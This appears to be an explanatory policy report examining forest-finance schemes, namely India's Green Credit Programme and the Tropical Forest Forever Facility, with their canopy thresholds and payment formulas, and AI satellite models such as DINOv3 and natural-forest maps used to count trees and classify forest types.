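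The threshold could also have the opposite effect if it discourages companies from choosing dry land where trees are unlikely to reach 40%. The Indian Council of Forestry Research and Education, which administers the programme, describes it in *Green Credit Programme* as a land bank from which companies choose blocks. Companies would presumably prefer wetter sites, including wetter grassland, or open forest that is already close to 40%.

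Indian agencies have no agreed definition of degraded land, as SCC Online's *Green Credit Programme Ecological Concerns* points out. This matters because the ministry's guidelines cite 348,789 square kilometres of open forest and scrub as part of the case for restoration. The dense forest that thinned into those two categories between 2011 and 2021 amounts to only about 13% of that area. The rest either lost its trees earlier or never had many, and a current canopy map cannot show which, though a map of natural vegetation might.

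Open land also often has people on it. IndiaSpend's *What's Ailing India's Green Credit Programme?* describes an 84-hectare block funded by the state-owned company Coal India. An inspection team wrote that the remaining "encroachments" there had to be removed before planting could start. An official at the programme's administrator told IndiaSpend that evictions were a matter for the state and unrelated to the programme.

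### Exchanging credits for cleared forest

The September 2025 guidelines let a company use credited land in place of ordinary replacement planting. It must offer more land than it clears:

- Central government agencies and companies, power lines and mines for critical minerals must offer twice the cleared area.
- Mines for certain other minerals must offer three times the area.
- Most other projects must offer four times the area, or twice if the state is more than a third forest and certifies that it has no suitable non-forest land.

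Suppose a government-owned coal company clears 100 hectares of old natural forest with 80% canopy cover. In exchange, it offers 200 hectares of former scrub where planting has raised canopy cover from 5% to 40% in a few years. The forest cover these sites contribute to the national total doubles, from 100 hectares to 200, but the area under tree crowns falls from 90 hectares to 80, and the remaining trees are only a few years old.

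The exchange can be worse. If the 200 hectares were already open forest with 35% canopy, the company adds only 10 hectares of canopy to make up for the 80 it removed. The land would still qualify because the guidelines set no minimum increase in canopy.

Credited land is already forest in government records, so an exchange adds no new forest land to replace what the company cleared. The credited land can also be in a different state, if that state agrees. Animals that lived in the cleared forest, and people who gathered food or firewood there, would not benefit from trees a thousand kilometres away. The guidelines do prevent companies from using credits to meet planting obligations tied to a specific site.

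The company must pay for ten years of maintenance, but the guidelines do not require another canopy check after the exchange. If the trees burned in year eleven, the original forest clearing would still count as fully compensated.

### The government's case and events in 2026

The government's main argument is that degraded forest needs more money than the state provides. Public funds pay for most restoration, and the loss of dense forest in the 2010s shows they were not enough. Finding non-forest land for replacement planting is also hard in heavily forested states.

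Lokmat Times' *Centre identifies degraded forest land across states for restoration* (2026) reports a March 2026 official statement that answers some of the criticisms. Two officials check that no other scheme has already planted each block or reserved it for planting. Natural regrowth counts towards the 40%, which corresponds to the Survey's moderately dense class. The ministry also expects the restored forests to increase biodiversity and give local people more fodder, timber and water.

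These are reasonable aims, and 40% canopy could be a fair early sign of recovery if officials chose only land that had recently lost its trees. But the canopy test does not measure biodiversity or fodder. In Kangra, the trees villagers valued became scarcer in the plantations while dense canopy stayed about the same.

The programme is still small. By March 2026 the government had allotted 4,391 hectares, according to The NFA Post's *Govt Allots 4391 Hectares Of Land For Green Credit Programme*. Trees planted in 2024 will not turn five until 2029, so it is too early to know how many blocks will pass the new test.

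The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 4 of 2026* (2026) found that the Green India Mission, an older planting programme, had worked on about 148,000 hectares in the ten years to March 2025, against a target of 2.8 million hectares by 2018. The mission had received less than half of its planned funding. The New Indian Express' *CAG flags poor planning, funding gaps* (2026) reports that forest cover increased on only 34,000 hectares, 98% short of the target of 1.4 million. In November, a parliamentary committee said it was dissatisfied with the mission's progress and the ministry's lack of concrete action, according to Hindustan Times' *Only 5% targets met* (2026).

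India's reported forest and tree cover still rose, from 24.62% of the country in the Forest Survey's 2021 report to 25.17% in its 2023 report. That increase is equivalent to about 1.8 million hectares, more than 50 times the increase in forest cover credited to the mission in ten years, so the national total is poor evidence that government planting works.

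## The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and its canopy threshold

India's programmes mostly pay for new trees. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, the Brazilian-led fund launched in November 2025, would pay governments for natural forest already standing. Its designers excluded plantations and naturally open land, which avoids some of the worst problems in Chile and India. But a country could let loggers thin a rainforest until tree crowns covered only a quarter of the ground, and its payment would not change.

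### The fund in late 2026

REDD+ rewards countries for reducing deforestation, so a country that has never cleared much forest gains little from it. Ane Alencar, science director at the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, which advised on the creation of the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, told Dialogue Earth that countries end up with no direct benefit from having forests. The facility is meant to fill that gap by paying up to 74 developing countries about $4 a year for each hectare of moist tropical or subtropical forest. Governments would have to pass at least 20% of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities, and could choose which forest policies to fund with the rest.

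The money would come from borrowing at low interest and lending at higher interest. Governments and philanthropies would provide $25 billion, private investors would buy $100 billion of the fund's bonds, and the fund would invest the total, largely in the bonds of developing countries. TFFF's February 2025 draft assumed that these investments would earn 7.6% and the capital would cost 4.9%, which leaves about $3.4 billion a year for forests. Forest countries would be paid last, so a bad year for the investments would reduce their payments before anyone else's. The draft's modelling gave a 60% chance that payments would have to fall at some point, though by only about 2% on average.

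Pledges have fallen far short of $25 billion. According to SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026), a paper from a German policy institute, Norway offered $3 billion at the launch, Brazil and Indonesia $1 billion each, and France $500 million. Germany added $1.15 billion over ten years. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) records a British loan of £400 million in September 2026. Good Good Good's *Netherlands pledges $500 million to help conserve tropical forests* (2026) reports that the Dutch pledge of $500 million also covers ten years.

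By mid-November 2026, commitments totaled just under $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026). The goal was $10 billion by the end of the year. Norway, the largest sponsor, will not sign an agreement or release its money unless sponsor countries reach that goal in time, EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026) reports. Canada's pledge of up to C$560 million would not close the gap by itself.

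The facility's institutions are further along than its funding. Eco-Business' *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* reports that it has an interim charter and a board, and is hosted at the World Bank. However, FAO still describes the operations manual, which will contain the detailed monitoring rules, as forthcoming. Until it is published, the best guides to those rules are Brazil's concept notes, the latest from October 2025.

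### What counts as eligible forest

A hectare earns the annual payment if it meets these conditions:

- It lies in the tropical or subtropical moist broadleaf zone on a fixed map of the world's natural vegetation, or in mangroves next to that zone.
- Its canopy cover is above a threshold that the country sets between 20% and 30% when it joins.
- It is not a plantation, which the February draft defines as a monoculture, or a stand of extremely low diversity, that people planted for farming, timber or pulp.
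- It is not afforested land, meaning forest in a place where forest did not grow historically or does not belong ecologically.

These rules are much better than the forest definition that most governments use when they report to FAO. A Chilean landowner's pines would earn nothing, and a government that replaced rainforest with eucalyptus would lose the payment for that land and face a heavy deduction for clearing it. The map leaves out savannas and natural grasslands, so planting trees there would earn nothing either. Native forest that regrows or is replanted on formerly forested land does count.

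Excluding plantations still leaves some doubtful cases. Many of the mixed plantings in Sichuan had only a few tree species, and it is unclear whether a verifier would call that "extremely low" diversity. The definition also depends on why somebody planted the trees, which a satellite image doesn't show.

The canopy test is less demanding. The February draft specifies optical images with pixels no larger than 30 metres and a map that classifies land in one-hectare blocks. These images show how much ground the canopy covers, but they do not directly measure tree height. The draft would have let a country choose any threshold of 20% or more, but TFFF's September 2025 overview gives a range of 20% to 30%, which seems to rule out a country choosing 60%.

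The country as a whole must also lose no more than 0.5% of its eligible forest a year, averaged over three years, and the rate of loss must be falling when the country joins. Under the February draft, a country whose rate later rose from one year to the next would receive nothing for that year, except after some natural disasters.

The September overview also addresses the risk that a government could protect its rainforest but let ranchers clear dry forest, which earns no payment. Countries with less than 90% of their forest in the moist zone must therefore monitor all their forest, and the fund can suspend payments if they do not deal with clearing outside that zone.

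### What clearing, burning and logging cost

The annual payment for a country that meets these conditions is

Payment = $4 × (*A* − 100*D*₁ − 200*D*₂ − 35*F*)

where *A* is the eligible area in hectares. *D*₁ is the area cleared per year, up to 0.3% of *A*, and *D*₂ is any further clearing, up to 0.5%. *F* is the area that burned but still counts as forest. The payment is zero if total clearing exceeds 0.5%.

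Suppose a country has 200 million hectares of forest with 80% canopy cover and has chosen the 20% threshold. It would receive $800 million if none of the forest were damaged. The table shows what it would receive if it cleared, burned or logged 500,000 hectares every year.

| What happens to 500,000 hectares a year | Hectares deducted | Payment | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranchers clear them | 50 million | $600 million | $200 million |
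| Fire damages them, but they remain forest | 17.5 million | $730 million | $70 million |
| Loggers thin them to 25% canopy | 0 | $800 million | $0 |
| Loggers thin them to 15% canopy | 50 million | $600 million | $200 million |

The third row shows the gap in the rules. Thinning the canopy from 80% to 25% removes more than two-thirds of it, yet the land still passes the test and the formula deducts nothing for the logging. The fund treats the land as deforested only when the canopy falls below the threshold. The formula therefore gives a government no reason to stop loggers at 60%, though it has a strong reason to stop them at 25%.

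Most commercial logging never brings canopy cover near the threshold. Ordinary selective logging removes a small number of large trees and leaves cover well above 30%, although Bourgoin and colleagues found that it reduces the forest's height by 15% on average. The missing deduction therefore matters more in practice than the exact threshold.

Under the lower deduction in the February 2025 draft, the fires in the example would have cost $50 million. Plant-for-the-Planet, a German forest organisation, welcomed the stronger penalty in the August version, but still warned in its later article *Three days to TFFF launch* that governments might concentrate on deforestation and neglect degradation. In its model of current forest losses, deductions for clearing were about six times those for degradation.

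Logging could indirectly cost a government money, because degraded forest is more likely to be cleared later, and the fund would then deduct at least 100 hectares for each hectare cleared. *New financing mechanism for rainforest conservation* (Hoel-Holt and Valseth, 2025), an assessment for Rainforest Foundation Norway, gives this link as one reason to expect the facility to discourage degradation. But the risk of later deductions would influence only a government that looked years ahead and expected settlers or ranchers to follow the loggers.

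### Whether the deductions are large enough

Most of the incentive comes from the deductions rather than the $4 payment. Hoel-Holt and Valseth calculated what a country loses by clearing one more hectare. With an annual payment *s*, a discount rate *r*, annual growth in payments *g* and a deduction of *m* hectares, the loss is

*s*/(*r* − *g*) + *ms*

If payments grow by 2% a year and the discount rate is 10%, the future payments on that hectare are worth $50 today ($4/0.08). The deduction adds $400 or $800, for a total of $450 or $850.

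This is more than some uses of the land are worth. Hoel-Holt and Valseth cite estimates that a hectare is worth $218 over 30 years for dairy cows in Brazil and $525 for medium-sized cattle farming. But soy in Brazil is worth about $4,160, and palm oil in Indonesia between $1,219 and $4,242. The estimates are old and prices have changed, but the facility would struggle to compete with the most profitable crops.

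The government receives the payment, but a rancher or company usually decides whether to clear a hectare. A government that wants to avoid the deduction has to pass the incentive on, for instance by paying landowners or enforcing the law. Much of the clearing in the Amazon is already illegal, so spending the money on inspectors might achieve more than one would expect from the formula.

A shortage of capital would also weaken the deductions. If sponsors provide $10 billion instead of $25 billion and everything else shrinks in proportion, the payment falls from $4 to $1.60 a hectare. The deduction is then 100 times the lower payment, according to a Mongabay article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Clearing a hectare would cost $160 instead of $400, or $180 including the lost future payments. Even $180 is less than the estimated value of the Brazilian dairy farm.

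The deductions also stop abruptly at the 0.5% cap. If the country in the example cleared exactly 1 million hectares a year, it would lose 140 million hectares' worth of payments and still receive $240 million. If it cleared slightly more, it would lose the entire $240 million. Any further clearing would carry no additional penalty, because the fund only deducts from the payment and doesn't charge countries beyond it.

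### How the choice of map changes the payment

A country near the cap could gain or lose a great deal depending on how it measures clearing. In TFFF's February draft, the 2022 figures for the whole zone from Global Forest Watch and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are far apart.

| Dataset | Forest (million hectares) | Cleared (million hectares) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre | 1,080 | 2.0 | 0.19% |
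| Global Forest Watch, over 20% canopy | 1,306 | 8.2 | 0.63% |
| Global Forest Watch, over 50% canopy | 1,195 | 7.3 | 0.62% |

Global Forest Watch showed 21% more forest than the European data and four times as much clearing. Since 2021, the clearing rate had more than halved in the European data but had risen in Global Forest Watch. The fund's three-year average would smooth out some of this, but a country needs a falling rate to join.

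Neither dataset measures exactly what the fund needs to measure. Plant-for-the-Planet notes that Global Forest Watch records any loss of tree cover, even where the forest will grow back, so its data probably overstate deforestation. The European map omits subtropical forest and does not let users exclude land below the canopy threshold.

At the European long-run average rate of 0.31%, the country with 200 million hectares clears 620,000 hectares a year and receives $544 million. If the Global Forest Watch long-run average of 0.63% is used for the same forest, the country is over the cap and receives nothing.

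Plant-for-the-Planet modelled payments with each dataset. Its preferred version uses European data for tropical forest and Global Forest Watch data for subtropical forest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Myanmar and Thailand would each get a large payment in one version and none in the other. The DRC alone could receive up to $460 million a year. Even in the preferred version, Indonesia would receive nothing until its deforestation rate began to fall, and China would not qualify because its rate was too high.

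The fund lets countries use their own maps. If it approved maps like both of these, a country near the cap would do better with the one that shows less clearing, while a country with almost no clearing would do better with the one that shows more forest. Each could choose the map that gives it the larger payment without reporting a false number.

The main safeguard is the third-party review of each country's system, which the February draft would repeat every three to five years. The reviewer would certify the method, so it could approve a sound one that happened to favor the country. SWP adds that the reviewers are typically firms from the voluntary carbon market, where weak monitoring has damaged trust in forest projects.

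Hoel-Holt and Valseth argue that satellite measurement and a fixed ecological zone leave countries less room to adjust their reporting. That is true compared with REDD+, where countries can gain by inflating their reference levels. The facility instead compares this year's forest with last year's. But the choice of map still leaves plenty of room for adjustment, and only the operations manual can reduce it.

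The threshold had much less effect on these past figures. Raising it from 20% to 50% in the Global Forest Watch data removes 9% of the area counted as forest and barely changes the rate of loss. The threshold may still matter, because no government had yet been paid to keep its canopy cover just above it.

### The critics and their remedies

Forest scientists have objected most strongly to the 20% canopy threshold. In *Bringing finance to forests*, an article from the US research centre Woodwell Climate, Glenn Bush calls land with that much cover "a field". Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) cites ecologists who warned that the threshold was "not scientifically credible" and would allow payments where companies were logging primary forest. Fern, a European forest campaign group, objects to applying the same low threshold everywhere, however dense the forest would naturally be.

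Bush and his colleague Patrick Fedor want a threshold of 60% or even 80%. In a memo to the fund's secretariat, they concluded that a higher threshold with adjusted payments could protect richer forests without a larger budget. With a 60% threshold, loggers in the example could remove only a quarter of the canopy, instead of three-quarters, before the country lost $400 a hectare.

The drawback is that forest below the new threshold would lose its protection. TFFF replied to the ecologists that including forest with lower canopy cover gives countries an incentive to maintain it. The deductions strengthen this argument, because under the present rules clearing a hectare with 40% canopy costs a country at least $450. With a 60% threshold, that hectare would not count as forest, so a rancher could clear it without reducing the country's payment. About 111 million hectares, an area larger than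 Bolivia, have between 20% and 50% canopy cover, according to the Global Forest Watch figures.

The fund could avoid this by keeping 20% as the point at which land counts as deforested, but paying the full $4 only for denser forest. Project Drawdown credits the facility with being measurable but calls its forest definition the "biggest flaw". It similarly proposes a premium for areas of high ecological quality.

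A premium alone would probably not stop much logging, though, so the fund would need a deduction as well. Suppose the fund paid $4 for a hectare with 80% canopy and reduced the payment in proportion to the canopy, so that a hectare with 25% canopy earned $1.25. Thinning a hectare from 80% to 25% would then cost the country $2.75 a year, which is worth about $34 today on Hoel-Holt and Valseth's assumptions, whereas a burned hectare costs $140.

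A higher threshold would also miss ordinary selective logging, which may leave the canopy at 70% but damage the largest trees. Greenpeace (2025) focuses on this problem, calling payments for standing forest during destructive degradation a "perverse incentive" and asking for cutting-edge monitoring. Fern wants the fund to track the human causes of degradation. Measuring yearly changes in canopy, height or biomass would reveal much more of the logging than any single threshold.

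Project Drawdown also warns that a low threshold creates an incentive to clear or degrade much of a forest before placing it under the fund. The entry rules give some protection against a rush to clear, since they cover deforestation over the previous three years. They have no such check on logging, so a government could sell timber licences now and join with the thinned forest later.

Other critics reject the fund altogether. Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) calls it a "false solution" because it relies on private investment and debt from the global South, which better monitoring would not change.

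### Simplicity, sovereignty and later improvement

The designers defend the test partly on grounds of simplicity. The February draft describes the fund as a "minimum viable product" and lists simplicity among its principles. Payments based on biomass or species would need more data and give governments more to dispute.

This is a good argument for keeping canopy cover as the basis of the payment, but a weaker one for leaving logging out, since the formula already has a separate term for fire. Logging could be added to that term without making the formula more complicated. In the example, deducting the same 35 hectares for each of the 500,000 logged hectares would cost the country $70 million. The logging would be difficult to detect, however, because a gap left by one large tree is much harder to see from space than a burn scar.

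Countries can use their own maps, set their own threshold within the range and decide how to spend most of the money because the fund respects their sovereignty. Many already have national monitoring systems and forest definitions, and might refuse to join a fund that ignored them. National maps can also be better than global ones, since local experts know which green areas are rubber or oil palm plantations. As a reasonable compromise, the fund could accept countries' own figures but publish them beside an independent estimate made with the same method for every country. It would then have to explain any large difference before paying.

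The September overview provides for regular technical reviews and allows the fund to change the deductions as science advances. A committee of experts would periodically revise the method to include forms of degradation other than fire. FAO already leads an expert group developing better ways to monitor degraded forest, and it planned to support Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya, Papua New Guinea and Peru with their monitoring in 2026.

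Starting with fire is defensible if the alternative was to delay the fund for years. But a deduction for logging may be harder to add later than at the start, because governments that earn money from timber would by then be receiving payments that the deduction would reduce. Loggers might also hurry to finish before the change. The fund could prevent that by announcing that any future rule will count logging from the day a country joins.

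The expert group will also have to decide how much logging should trigger a deduction. The research in Sabah suggests that a forest can lose up to about 30% of its biomass and keep most of its ecological character, so a flat deduction would penalize careful harvesting as heavily as severe damage. A deduction that rises with the loss would fit the evidence better, though it would be somewhat less simple. For now, governments deciding whether to join do not know when logging will begin to reduce their payments, or by how much.

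## AI systems that verify trees and forest cover from images

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility would pay governments according to maps that software makes from satellite images. TerraFund, a much smaller fund for restoring land in Africa, already uses an AI model to count its projects' trees from space. Such models can measure trees cheaply, but they apply whatever definition of a tree or forest their developers trained them on, which usually leaves out wildlife.

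### How TerraFund counts trees

The World Resources Institute (WRI), the research organisation behind Global Forest Watch, founded TerraFund in 2021 with One Tree Planted and Realize Impact. TerraFund gives local organisations grants, loans and equity investments of $50,000 to $500,000. Its first two rounds funded 198 projects, 78% of them agroforestry. One organisation may work on more than a thousand small plots, so counting every tree by hand would be slow and expensive.

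WRI's *Land restoration from planting to proof*, a 2026 guidebook to the fund's monitoring, describes two methods that WRI tried first. Judging satellite images by eye was too subjective and inaccurate. Drones took very sharp pictures but cost too much once WRI included pilots and data storage.

WRI then turned to DINOv3, an image model that Meta developed with its help and released in August 2025. Meta pretrains DINO models on pictures with no labels for their contents. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, and the software adjusts one copy to make its output match the other's. The second copy is a slowly updated average of the first, and further rules prevent the network from giving every picture the same output. Two crops of one orchard share few exact pixels, so the outputs can match only if they reflect things the crops have in common, such as texture and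 spacing.

The pretrained model produces a long list of numbers for each small patch of an image. These numbers don't yet identify trees, so developers add a final part called a detection head and train it on images in which the trees are already marked. The detection head uses the numbers to draw a box around each tree crown, and the number of boxes is the tree count. Because the pretrained model already largely distinguishes one texture from another, this stage needs far fewer labelled examples than training a model from scratch. WRI calibrated its model with field data from TerraFund projects.

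The guidebook describes a version built on the older DINOv2, which its developers pretrained on 18 million high-resolution images. Both versions use very high-resolution satellite images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a sapling with a crown one metre wide covers about nine pixels.

A model with a different final part can estimate canopy height instead of drawing boxes. Developers fit that part to laser measurements from aircraft, and the model can then estimate a height for each pixel of an ordinary image. According to Meta's *How DINOv3 is helping World Resources Institute restore forests and farms globally* (2025), switching from DINOv2 to DINOv3 cut the average height error in one region of Kenya from 4.1 metres to 1.2. An error of 4.1 metres could easily put a stand of trees on the wrong side of FAO's 5-metre minimum for forest.

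WRI uses the model to count trees before planting, two or three years later, and at the end of a project. It subtracts the first count from the later one and compares the difference with the project's report. Suppose a project reports 10,000 trees planted and 70% survival, or 7,000 living trees. If the model counts 1,200 trees before planting and 8,000 afterwards, the difference is 6,800, which supports the report. If the difference were 3,000, WRI would ask for more information or send someone to count the trees.

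### Accuracy and cost

WRI describes its preliminary results as "80% as accurate" as measuring trees in the field, at 3% of the cost, and reports that the model can detect saplings eight months after planting. In its announcement of the guidebook, WRI makes the stronger claim that the AI count is as accurate as field measurement for most projects and costs 1% as much. Field crews still count the trees on the other 20% of projects, according to the announcement. The guidebook estimates a saving of $4 million across the first 198 projects.

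The saving is large even on the least favourable of these figures. The accuracy is harder to judge, because WRI does not explain whether the 80% refers to a site's total or to individual trees, and the two can differ greatly. If a model misses 200 of 1,000 trees and mistakes 200 shrubs for trees, its total is exactly right, but a fifth of the "trees" it counted are shrubs. WRI has also not settled how far a project's report may differ from the count before it fails, and plans to publish the allowed range after more testing.

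Subtracting one count from another can magnify errors. Suppose a farm has 400 trees and a project adds 600. If the model counts 10% too few at the start and 10% too many at the end, the counts are 360 and 1,100, and the apparent gain of 740 trees is 23% too high. Errors in the same direction would distort the gain less, so WRI would benefit from using similar images and the same model for both dates.

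The count also works badly in dense forest. When crowns grow together, a satellite can no longer separate them or detect young trees underneath, so WRI sends field crews to these sites. A project that restores closed forest may therefore become harder for the model to check as it succeeds.

Natural regrowth is also hard to verify from images. At least 40% of TerraFund's portfolio uses assisted natural regeneration, in which people keep out fire and livestock so that trees return without planting. According to the guidebook, satellites cannot easily identify these trees for five to ten years, by which time a six-year project may be over. WRI mainly measures this work in hectares instead. A fund that paid only for trees the model had counted would favour planting over regrowth, even though regrowth is often cheaper and usually better evidence of a recovering ecosystem.

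### Which payments depend on the count

TerraFund does not pay projects per tree, and under the guidebook a large gap between the count and a project's report leads to a field check rather than an automatic change in payment. Good financial management helps a project receive its next instalment, and WRI can suspend payments if a project's spending goes seriously wrong. However, Meta reports that WRI already uses the count to recommend successful projects for more financing.

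People still check much of the rest. WRI staff visit the sites, compare reported jobs with employment records and talk to local residents. Each project is due at least one visit according to the guidebook, and three over five years according to the announcement. Local organisations report which species they plant, and WRI reviews those reports. The satellite count cannot confirm the species, so the model does not independently check the information that matters most for biodiversity.

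WRI proposes three arrangements that would tie money directly to the model's results:

- Cocoa companies would repay a donor for native trees on their suppliers' farms, for each year that the model confirmed the trees were alive.
- A wildlife tour operator would pay a development bank once an agreed number of new trees were growing in chimpanzee habitat. The bank would use the money to repay investors who had bought a bond to fund the planting.
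- A European buyer would pay a Kenyan company extra for mango pulp if it met a yearly target for verified trees, which would lower the company's effective interest rate.

The cocoa proposal is the easiest to defend because the company wants living trees on farms, and counting living trees comes close to measuring that. Someone would still have to check that the trees were native.

The chimpanzee proposal is riskier because it uses trees as a proxy for habitat. If the operator paid $1 a year per tree, a hectare planted with 1,100 closely spaced eucalyptus trees would earn $1,100, while a hectare with 500 native trees of mixed species would earn $500. Even if the model counted every tree correctly, more money would go to the worse habitat. WRI wants to reward "the right trees in the right places" and suggests that researchers design indicators linking trees to biodiversity, but a box around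 a tree's crown cannot show whether it is the right tree.

WRI admits that tree counts are an "incomplete stand-in" for the benefits of restoration, and argues for starting with what it can measure cheaply and at scale. That approach is reasonable for TerraFund as it now works, because WRI also vets applicants before funding them and monitors jobs, training and community involvement. It would be less reasonable for an outside buyer who paid for verified trees and checked nothing else.

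### How labels carry a definition into a model

People label the images used to train a forest classifier, and training adjusts the model to match those labels more closely. If the labellers mark every site with more than 20% canopy cover as forest, a eucalyptus plantation and a rainforest get the same label, and telling them apart would not improve the model's score.

The images may well contain the missing information, as the Canadian models of bird habitat showed, but fitting a model to canopy labels does not train it to use that information.

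Suppose a fund wants to protect natural habitat that still has its native animals. It uses a model to predict the 20% canopy label for 1,000 sites, and its predictions match the label at 95% of the sites on each type of land.

| Land | Sites | Model passes | Correct by the label | Correct by the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural forest with its animals | 400 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Eucalyptus plantation | 160 | 152 | 152 | 8 |
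| Natural forest without large animals | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Natural savanna with 10% canopy | 40 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| Pasture | 300 | 15 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 1,000 | 644 | 950 (95%) | 680 (68%) |

Of the 644 sites that pass, 262 (41%) are false acceptances, but only 15 of these, all pastures, are errors according to the label. A model that matched every label would still score only 70% against the fund's purpose, so years of work on the last 5% of label accuracy would raise that score by just two percentage points.

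The gap also depends on where developers test the model. In a district with only intact forest and pasture, the model would score 95% against both the label and the purpose, so developers would not notice a problem. If landowners planted eucalyptus on 200 of the 300 pastures in the example, accuracy against the label would stay at 95%, but accuracy against the purpose would fall from 68% to 50%.

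Developers can also write a definition into a map's rules. In *GFC2020*, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues describe how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre mapped the world's forests under FAO's definition. The Centre combined existing maps of tree cover, then excluded trees that were too short or stood on farmland or in towns. These rules removed 578 million hectares, or 11% of the world's tree cover, without any new images. The map kept timber plantations because FAO counts them as forest.

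A model can learn labelling habits that aren't part of the category definitions. For *Global forest typology at 10-meter resolution for forest and land-use monitoring*, Neumann, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort the world's land into six types, including primary forest and naturally regenerating forest. The people who had labelled much of the training data tended to class mature forest near roads, settlements or farms as regenerating, even where its canopy looked undisturbed, and the model did the same worldwide.

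The new map shows regenerating forest in about 9% of the area that an earlier map classed as primary tropical forest, partly because labellers tended to mark forest near roads as regenerating. They had some basis for this, since trees near forest edges do tend to be shorter. But a fund that used the map to pay more for primary forest would pay less for forest beside a road, even though its mandate didn't mention roads.

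### Maps that separate natural forest from plantations

A fund that wants to exclude plantations needs labels that distinguish them from natural forest. *Natural forests of the world* (Neumann, Raichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to provide them, a map of forests in 2020 from Google DeepMind, WRI and the research institute IIASA. The model uses satellite images from four seasons, along with elevation and location, to estimate the probability that each 10-metre pixel is natural forest. Seasonal changes help identify the vegetation, and fine texture can reveal planted rows.

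Because nobody could label enough pixels by hand, the team combined existing maps, some of them produced by other models, at 1.2 million locations. Where the maps conflicted or provided no label, the team left the pixel unlabelled and excluded it from training. These pixels made up 14% of the total and presumably included many of the hardest cases.

The map's overall accuracy is 92.2%, but a fund needs to know what share of the area mapped as natural forest is actually natural, since the rest is false acceptance. It also needs to know what share of all natural forest the map includes. The table gives both figures for this map, the preliminary version of the European Commission's forest-type map, and the 2026 map with six land types.

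| Map | Forest type | Mapped area that is correct | Real area included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Natural | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| European Commission, preliminary | Natural | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Google, 2026 | Natural | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Google, 2026 | Planted | 74.3% | 59.5% |

The first two rows come from one set of test sites and the last two from another, so small differences between the pairs mean little. The last row is the most worrying because the newest map misses two-fifths of the world's planted forest, and a quarter of what it shows as planted forest is not.

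The map's overall accuracy of 90.2% hides its errors on planted forest, because planted forest covers only about 2% of the world's land. If the map had missed all of it, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most about one percentage point. A fund should ask for the error rate on plantations in its own region before accepting a claim of 90% accuracy.

Even with the better figures, mistakes could be costly. If 8.4% of the mapped natural forest in a country with 200 million eligible hectares were something else, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility would pay about $67 million a year for that land at $4 a hectare. This is a rough illustration, because 8.4% is a global rate that includes northern countries with a lot of planted forest, and the rate in the Congo or the Amazon could be quite different.

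The 2025 map misses 6% of natural forest in South America, 30% in Africa and 47% in Australia and Oceania, though the last figure is very uncertain. Many of the confident omissions are in areas with sparse trees or near farms and settlements. A fund for moist forest would avoid some of the sparse woodland, but it would still have to distinguish natural forest from shaded cocoa, which can look similar because the crop grows under tall trees. The map also overestimates natural forest in Scandinavia, where planted trees may stand for up to 100 years, and wrongly labels some orchards in northern Turkey as forest.

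*Deep Learning for Forest Plantation Mapping in Godavari Districts of Andhra Pradesh* (More, Karpatne and colleagues, 2026) reports that small plantations in India are hard to map from moderate-resolution satellite images, and harder still when they are mixed with other vegetation.

When Neumann and colleagues accepted only places where the model gave natural forest a probability above 95%, 4 of 47 test sites were still wrong according to the reference labels. This suggests that a fund cannot eliminate false acceptances just by setting a stricter threshold, though the sample is small and some of the labels may be mistaken.

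A mature planting of native trees can look the same as natural regrowth, so some of the difficulty has little to do with image quality. For the 2026 map, Neumann and colleagues separated plantations from other planted forest by whether the owner fells the trees within 40 years. This criterion is another proxy, and the model has to predict it from how the trees look.

The European forest-type map distinguishes primary, naturally regenerating and planted forest. JRC's *Global map of forest types 2020* explains that the map combines datasets that indicate these types or "are proxies for" them, and that suitable data are scarce. NCASI, a forest-industry research body, tested the preliminary version in the United States. That version correctly classified only 53% of planted pine stands in the national inventory and 30% of naturally regenerating stands in company records from two southern states.

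The Joint Research Centre released a first full version in 2026. In Neumann and colleagues' tests, its overall accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 90.9% for their own map with the same four classes. It still did much worse on planted forest than on primary forest.

A fund that compares several of these maps can still miss errors, because the maps are not independent. The preliminary European map was one source of labels for Google's 2025 map, which in turn helped to label the 2026 map. Two maps can therefore agree because a mistake in one was carried into the other. A random sample of sites that experts have checked by hand would be a better test of a country's map, if it included enough plantations to give a useful error rate.

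These maps would exclude many plantations, but they would not solve the thinning problem in the Tropical Forest Forever Facility. Google's 2025 definition of natural forest includes degraded forest as long as its trees stay above the height and canopy thresholds, whether or not any animals remain. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer distinction between primary and regenerating forest could help the facility track damage other than fire, but the facility would need maps for later years that reliably show logging.

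### Who adopts satellite monitoring and why

Organisations that sell results to outside buyers are more likely to report using satellite monitoring. *Technology should support, not sideline, locally driven conservation and restoration monitoring*, by Werden, Löfqvist and colleagues, reports on a survey of 130 organisations that fund or coordinate reforestation. Among those that depend mainly on market sources, such as carbon credits and corporate sponsorship, 56% cited remote sensing as part of their checks, compared with 38% of those that depend on grants, governments or endowments.

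The difference appears larger among newer organisations. In the survey's statistical model, it is about 14 percentage points for organisations that began reforestation in 2005 and 38 points for those that began in 2025. Werden and colleagues describe this as growing adoption, but the model compares organisations by starting date and does not follow each one over time. The evidence that the two groups' trends differ is also borderline (p = 0.056).

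Satellites have rarely replaced people, since fewer than 2% of organisations in either group relied on remote sensing alone. Half of the market-funded organisations combined it with site visits. The data are limited because only 54% of the organisations answered the survey, and the researchers characterised the rest from public information.

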